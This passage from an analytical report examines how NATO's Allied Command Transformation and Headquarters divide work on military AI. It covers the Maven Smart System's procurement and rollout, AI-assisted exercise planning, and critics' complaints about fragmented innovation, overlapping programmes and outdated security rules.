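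The initiative came from a small group at SHAPE, now called Task Force Maven. Three of its members write in Wavell Room's *Making NATO More Agile and Lethal* that they worked on the underlying problems for about a year, often as volunteers, before the task force formally existed. They insist that every step, from requirement to funding, followed NATO's established procedures.

A SHAPE representative told Rozouvan (2025), in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, that the member states had agreed to let NCIA buy from Palantir without a competition. This probably saved time, as did choosing a finished commercial product that, according to SHAPE, nine member states already used. ACT had to develop AI FELIX from scratch, so the difference in speed is weak evidence of which command works better.

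Headquarters supported the purchase of Maven. The task force members name the office of the Chief Information Officer, which was then a separate office at Headquarters, as one of Maven's active supporters. They do not mention ACT, and neither does NCIA's announcement. ACT may have commented on the requirement, but there is no public evidence that it led any part of the purchase.

ACT's known involvement with Maven begins after NATO bought the system. In April 2025 an official at ACT's headquarters told Rozouvan that Maven would be demonstrated at that year's Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise, ACT's main exercise of that kind. For technical reasons, it would not be officially tested there alongside the other systems.

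Since then ACT has begun using Maven and developing tools for it. AI in Audacious Training, one of the projects the Adoption Board chose, uses Maven to prepare and run exercises. The software drafts storylines and incidents for planners to edit, and suggests how an opposing force might respond to allied moves. The Joint Warfare Centre in Norway oversaw development of these functions. The Joint Force Training Centre in Poland, also part of ACT, tried out an AI agent during an exercise in 2026.

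ACT had also sought an alternative in late 2025, when it asked industry for a tool to automate the writing and delivery of exercise scenarios, with the tool due in 2026 (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2025). Whether it bought one is not public.

The benefits for training are still unproven. In May 2026 the two centres were only drawing up a plan to compare the new methods with the old ones, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026). They may measure how long it takes to write an exercise, how quickly the opposing force responds and how much work the tools save.

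The evidence for Maven as a whole comes from more parts of NATO than the evidence for ACT's tools. On 26 June 2026, NCIA informed SHAPE in writing that the system had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June and met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately cleared it for use on the classified network. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), a reprint of a SHAPE news story, reports both the notification and the clearance. These show that the system works as specified and is secure enough to use, but not whether commanders make better decisions with it.

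The task force's director, Colonel Arnel David, put the number of users at more than 10,000 in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. His colleague Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke called Maven the largest AI provider in the Alliance. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of Joint Force Command Norfolk, was more cautious. In March 2026 he told Janes (2026) that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding" what Maven could do. His headquarters was due to start integrating the system in April or May.

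Maven's record on responsible use has the same gap as AI FELIX's. Gustave's presentation lists the six principles and the Review Board as part of NATO's policy, but does not describe an assessment of Maven. Lubecke gave one practical example of control. If a country supplies an image on condition that NATO does not use it for targeting, staff can tag it so that it never appears in the targeting tools. Such tagging enforces a country's restrictions, which is narrower than a review against all six principles.

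Maven was available to everyone in Allied Command Operations by the end of November 2026. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reports that NATO expects to extend the system to the whole NATO Enterprise, which includes ACT's headquarters in Norfolk.

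## Where responsibilities overlap and what critics say

Critics have complained for years that too many parts of NATO work on innovation with too little coordination. Most of this criticism is about the whole Alliance and new technologies in general, and none of it shows a dispute between ACT and Headquarters over AI. Some of the two bodies' work looks similar from outside, and NATO has published too little to rule out duplication.

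### Complaints about fragmented innovation

An early complaint came from six NATO staff members on the Alliance's Executive Development Programme, who studied how NATO could innovate better and summarised their results in an undated factsheet, *Fostering Alliance Innovation*. It probably dates from before 2020, because it refers to the 2016 Warsaw summit but not to the Innovation Board. NATO's lessons-learned centre hosts the factsheet, but only one of the six worked there.

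The team reviewed a compendium of NATO's innovation projects and found "little to no coordination" on work that required several bodies, and no agreement on what innovation in NATO was or who was doing it. ACT led 34 of the projects, and its usual partner was the other military command, Allied Command Operations, rather than Headquarters.

The team was more cautious about duplication, writing of "potential duplication of effort". The factsheet identifies no two projects that did the same job. The team proposed a coordinating body, an innovation officer in each NATO organisation and a shared database of needs and projects.

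In 2021 Soare listed "stovepiped innovation practices" among NATO's problems, meaning that separate groups innovate in isolation. She also listed slow adoption, low spending, technology gaps between allies and weak cooperation with the European Union. She was describing NATO's history of adaptation as a whole. Her brief mentions both ACT and the Innovation Unit at Headquarters, but she does not blame either or describe a conflict between them. She reports "political roadblocks" among member governments, which turned down the Secretary General's proposed innovation initiative and chose a more flexible, opt-in accelerator.

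In October 2023, a working group at Wilton Park, a British conference centre, counted ten kinds of participant in NATO innovation, "each with different agendas and priorities", according to *The Future War, Strategy and Technology Conference* (Lindley-French and Richards, 2023). Camille Grand, a former Assistant Secretary General for Defence Investment, chaired the group. The list includes the International Staff and the strategic commands, along with committees, agencies, member states and industry, but the group did not single out relations between ACT and Headquarters.

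It concluded that the way NATO organizes for innovation was not fit for purpose, and that companies had trouble working out whom to approach. It called for a high-level strategy setting out each NATO body's role, and suggested an "external and frank audit" of how well NATO supports innovation.

Grand and his co-chair, a retired American general, had both held senior posts in the Headquarters division for defence investment, so they knew the system well. The group also included employees of Anduril and Teledyne, two companies that sponsored the conference and could gain from faster purchasing. Its views on procurement therefore call for some caution, though its description of a crowded system calls for less. The group thought NATO's list of priority technologies was sound but objected to how NATO adopts them.

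France has won British, German and Italian support for another NATO AI body, a centre of excellence on defence AI in Rennes that is due to open in 2027, according to La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026). The United States initially resisted the idea. NATO is meanwhile reducing the number of such centres, and one in Utrecht that works on command and control is set to close. It is unclear how the Rennes centre would share work with ACT's data science and AI branch.

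### Friction between ACT and Headquarters

Lieutenant General Julazadeh, writing about capability development in general, remarked that his old post at ACT carried no power to enforce deadlines. This is the closest thing to a public complaint about relations between ACT and NATO Headquarters, though it concerns weak authority rather than a quarrel between them.

ACT and NATO Headquarters are friendly in public. Deputy Secretary General Radmila Shekerinska praised ACT for "driving transformation, innovation and adaptation" during a visit to Norfolk from 11 to 13 November 2026 (NATO, 2026). This is weak evidence of harmony, because official news releases rarely mention internal disputes. Arguments over draft policies would mostly take place in closed meetings and unpublished papers.

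Recent critics of NATO's AI work have looked elsewhere for the trouble:

- **Between the United States and Europe:** The International Centre for Defence and Security sees their policies on military AI drifting apart. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reported that Washington decides which allies can use the AI models most capable of cyber operations.
- **Between national rules on lethal force:** Two allies may share an autonomous system but set different thresholds for letting it act. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that NATO has not settled whose threshold applies. He wants each country to declare its own in machine-readable form before the allies field a shared system.
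- **Between NATO and the European Union:** GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* warns that NATO's focus on interoperability and the EU's focus on technological sovereignty could produce incompatible systems.

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, also found weaknesses in how quickly the Alliance can integrate forces and information. If these critics are right, merging the AI teams in Brussels and Norfolk would solve few of the problems they describe, because most of those lie with governments.

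### Two programmes called Strategic Foresight Analysis

The Digital Policy Committee oversees a framework called Strategic Foresight Analysis. ACT uses the same name for its own studies of long-term trends.

The committee's framework covers information and communications technology, including cyber defence. According to NATO, analysts use an AI-assisted toolkit to monitor new technologies and record promising products. Member states then receive a selection to consider when planning digital transformation, military capabilities and investment.

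ACT's foresight work covers a much wider subject. According to the conference report from NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), its foresight conference included sessions on relations between the great powers, how Russia and China see future warfare, and mobilising reserves. One session looked at science fiction and art as sources of ideas about the future.

The two efforts look complementary in subject matter. The committee needs to know which digital products NATO could adopt, while ACT studies the kinds of conflict NATO may have to prepare for. They could still overlap in capability planning, since both are meant to influence what NATO decides it needs. It is unclear how they are connected, because NATO's description of the committee's framework does not mention ACT's studies, explain the shared name or indicate whether the two programmes exchange data. ACT has representatives on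 the committee, so each side presumably knows about the other's work.

The committee's technology scanning seems more likely to overlap with the work of the NATO Chief Scientist. His office has published a survey of science and technology trends to 2043, which covers AI. It also worked with the Atlantic Council on a study of how adversaries might counter AI-enabled systems. The study used horizon scanning, expert interviews, a workshop and scenario models. Any duplication here would be between the committee and the Chief Scientist's office, and would not involve ACT.

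### The Innovation Board and the Adoption Board

The Innovation Board at Headquarters and ACT's Adoption Board both try to get new technology into use, but they have different jobs.

The Innovation Board still has the coordinating role that NATO gave it in 2020. As of November 2026, NATO says the board "drives coherence among innovation activities across NATO bodies", which is close to what the Executive Development Programme team had proposed.

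On paper, the two boards are complementary. The Adoption Board only chooses projects for ACT to back, and the Innovation Board can check whether those projects fit with work elsewhere. Public evidence does not show whether it does so. NATO's current description of the Innovation Board does not list its members or mention any power to stop a project that duplicates another. There is also no public record of the Innovation Board discussing the Adoption Board's choices.

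In 2025, NATO's leaders added the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which has a similar aim. It is supposed to bring new products into allied forces within 24 months. The plan mainly targets member states' own procurement procedures, which the Adoption Board does not control, so there is little direct overlap, but companies could easily confuse the two.

### Vandier's complaint about security rules

According to Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026), Admiral Pierre Vandier, the current SACT, complained in late November 2026 that NATO's use of AI was being held back by outdated security policies, which limit the allies' ability to share classified information. He also reportedly thought AI could help their military systems work together.

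Sputnik belongs to a Russian state media group and took the story from a publication called Rapporteur. ПРАЙМ, another outlet in the group, carried the story in Russian (*СМИ*, 2026) and attributed the main sentence to Rapporteur, not Vandier. The word "outdated" may therefore be a journalist's summary. Russian state media also have an interest in stories about NATO's weaknesses.

The criticism is still believable because officials at Headquarters have made similar complaints. In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, the deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, called on NATO to replace outdated policies on sharing commercially produced intelligence. Member states were sharing such data through exceptions and workarounds, according to Defense News' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026). Lynch wanted new classification guides, contract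 frameworks and rules on who may receive information. He argued that the path to an advantage in AI-enabled intelligence "runs primarily through governance", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026).

Tom Goffus, the assistant secretary general for operations, had made a related case six months earlier. He said NATO already had enough sensors to track many air threats over Europe, but their data sat in incompatible systems. He wanted a shared, cloud-based layer to move data securely between countries and classification levels. "This is not a technical problem," he said, according to Inside Defense's *NATO official* (2025). So the head of ACT and two senior officials in Brussels appear to want much the same kind of change.

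ACT cannot make that change alone. The Council approves NATO's common security policy, so changing it requires all member governments to agree. A country that supplies classified information also normally keeps a say over who may see it and how they may use it. The two Russian reports do not identify the policies Vandier had in mind, which could be NATO's common rules, national rules or both.

On 25 November Vandier presented his plan for a "combat cloud", which he wants in operation in 2027, to the 32 member states, according to La Lettre's *Les plans de Pierre Vandier pour le cloud de combat de l'Otan* (2026). A shared military cloud is of limited use if countries cannot put their classified data in it, so he had a practical reason to press for new rules that week, which may help to explain the complaint.

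Existing rules do not stop NATO from using AI on classified material. Allied Command Transformation says its question-answering assistant, AIDA, runs on NATO's classified network and draws on files at different classification levels. *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that a joint NATO-Ukraine training and analysis centre has also obtained a classified Google cloud service with AI tools. But AIDA searches documents that NATO already holds, so it does not get around a country's refusal to share its own intelligence, which is closer to Vandier's complaint.

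New security rules would not remove every obstacle either. An analysis quoted in the same article found little agreement across NATO on what counts as a "sovereign" cloud, and attributed procurement delays to the differences. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that allies are hiring national companies to build their own cloud services. Its report *Defend in the Clouds* (2025) calls NATO's data-sharing plans strong but argues that the work needs to go faster. It suggests voluntary national contributions as one way around allies' protectionism.

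### The case for dividing the work

NATO has responded to some of the criticism by adding coordination while keeping the bodies separate. The Innovation Board is meant to keep their projects consistent, and the Digital Policy Committee gives member states one lead committee for AI. NATO has also opened a "Front Door for Industry", a web portal that directs companies to contracts, innovation programmes and the right NATO bodies. The portal addresses the confusion that Grand's group described in 2023, but it does not reduce the number of bodies.

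A single lead committee can settle which of the member states' committees handles AI policy, but it does not run ACT's experiments or NCIA's purchases.

There is also a good argument for keeping political approval separate from military experiments, although NATO does not seem to have made it publicly. ACT can try a tool on its own staff without first getting 32 governments to agree, and can easily drop it if it fails. Governments keep control of later decisions about common funding or Alliance-wide rules. The Executive Development Programme team noted a general consensus that the creative part of innovation should be free and unstructured, but found that most organisations need more structure when they put ideas into practice and assess them.

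Separation should also mean that people other than a tool's builders help judge it. NATO's arrangement is weaker on this point than it looks, because ACT both builds AI tools and helps lead the Review Board, and project leaders assess their own compliance.

Too much distance between the two sides would also cause problems. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* calls for developers and military experts to work closely together from the start, and for decision-makers to understand how AI can fail. Officials who first see a system when they are asked to approve it may lack that understanding. Soare proposed a joint civil-military capability for assessing technology, which could bring the two sides together earlier while keeping their responsibilities separate.

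Dividing the work probably slows some projects down, but they can still move quickly. Lindley-French and Richards reported that by 2023 NCIA and the Chief Information Officer's office were cutting the time needed to acquire technology and software from four years to one, compared with four months in the private sector. In 2025 NATO bought Maven even faster, although its political and military sides were still separate.
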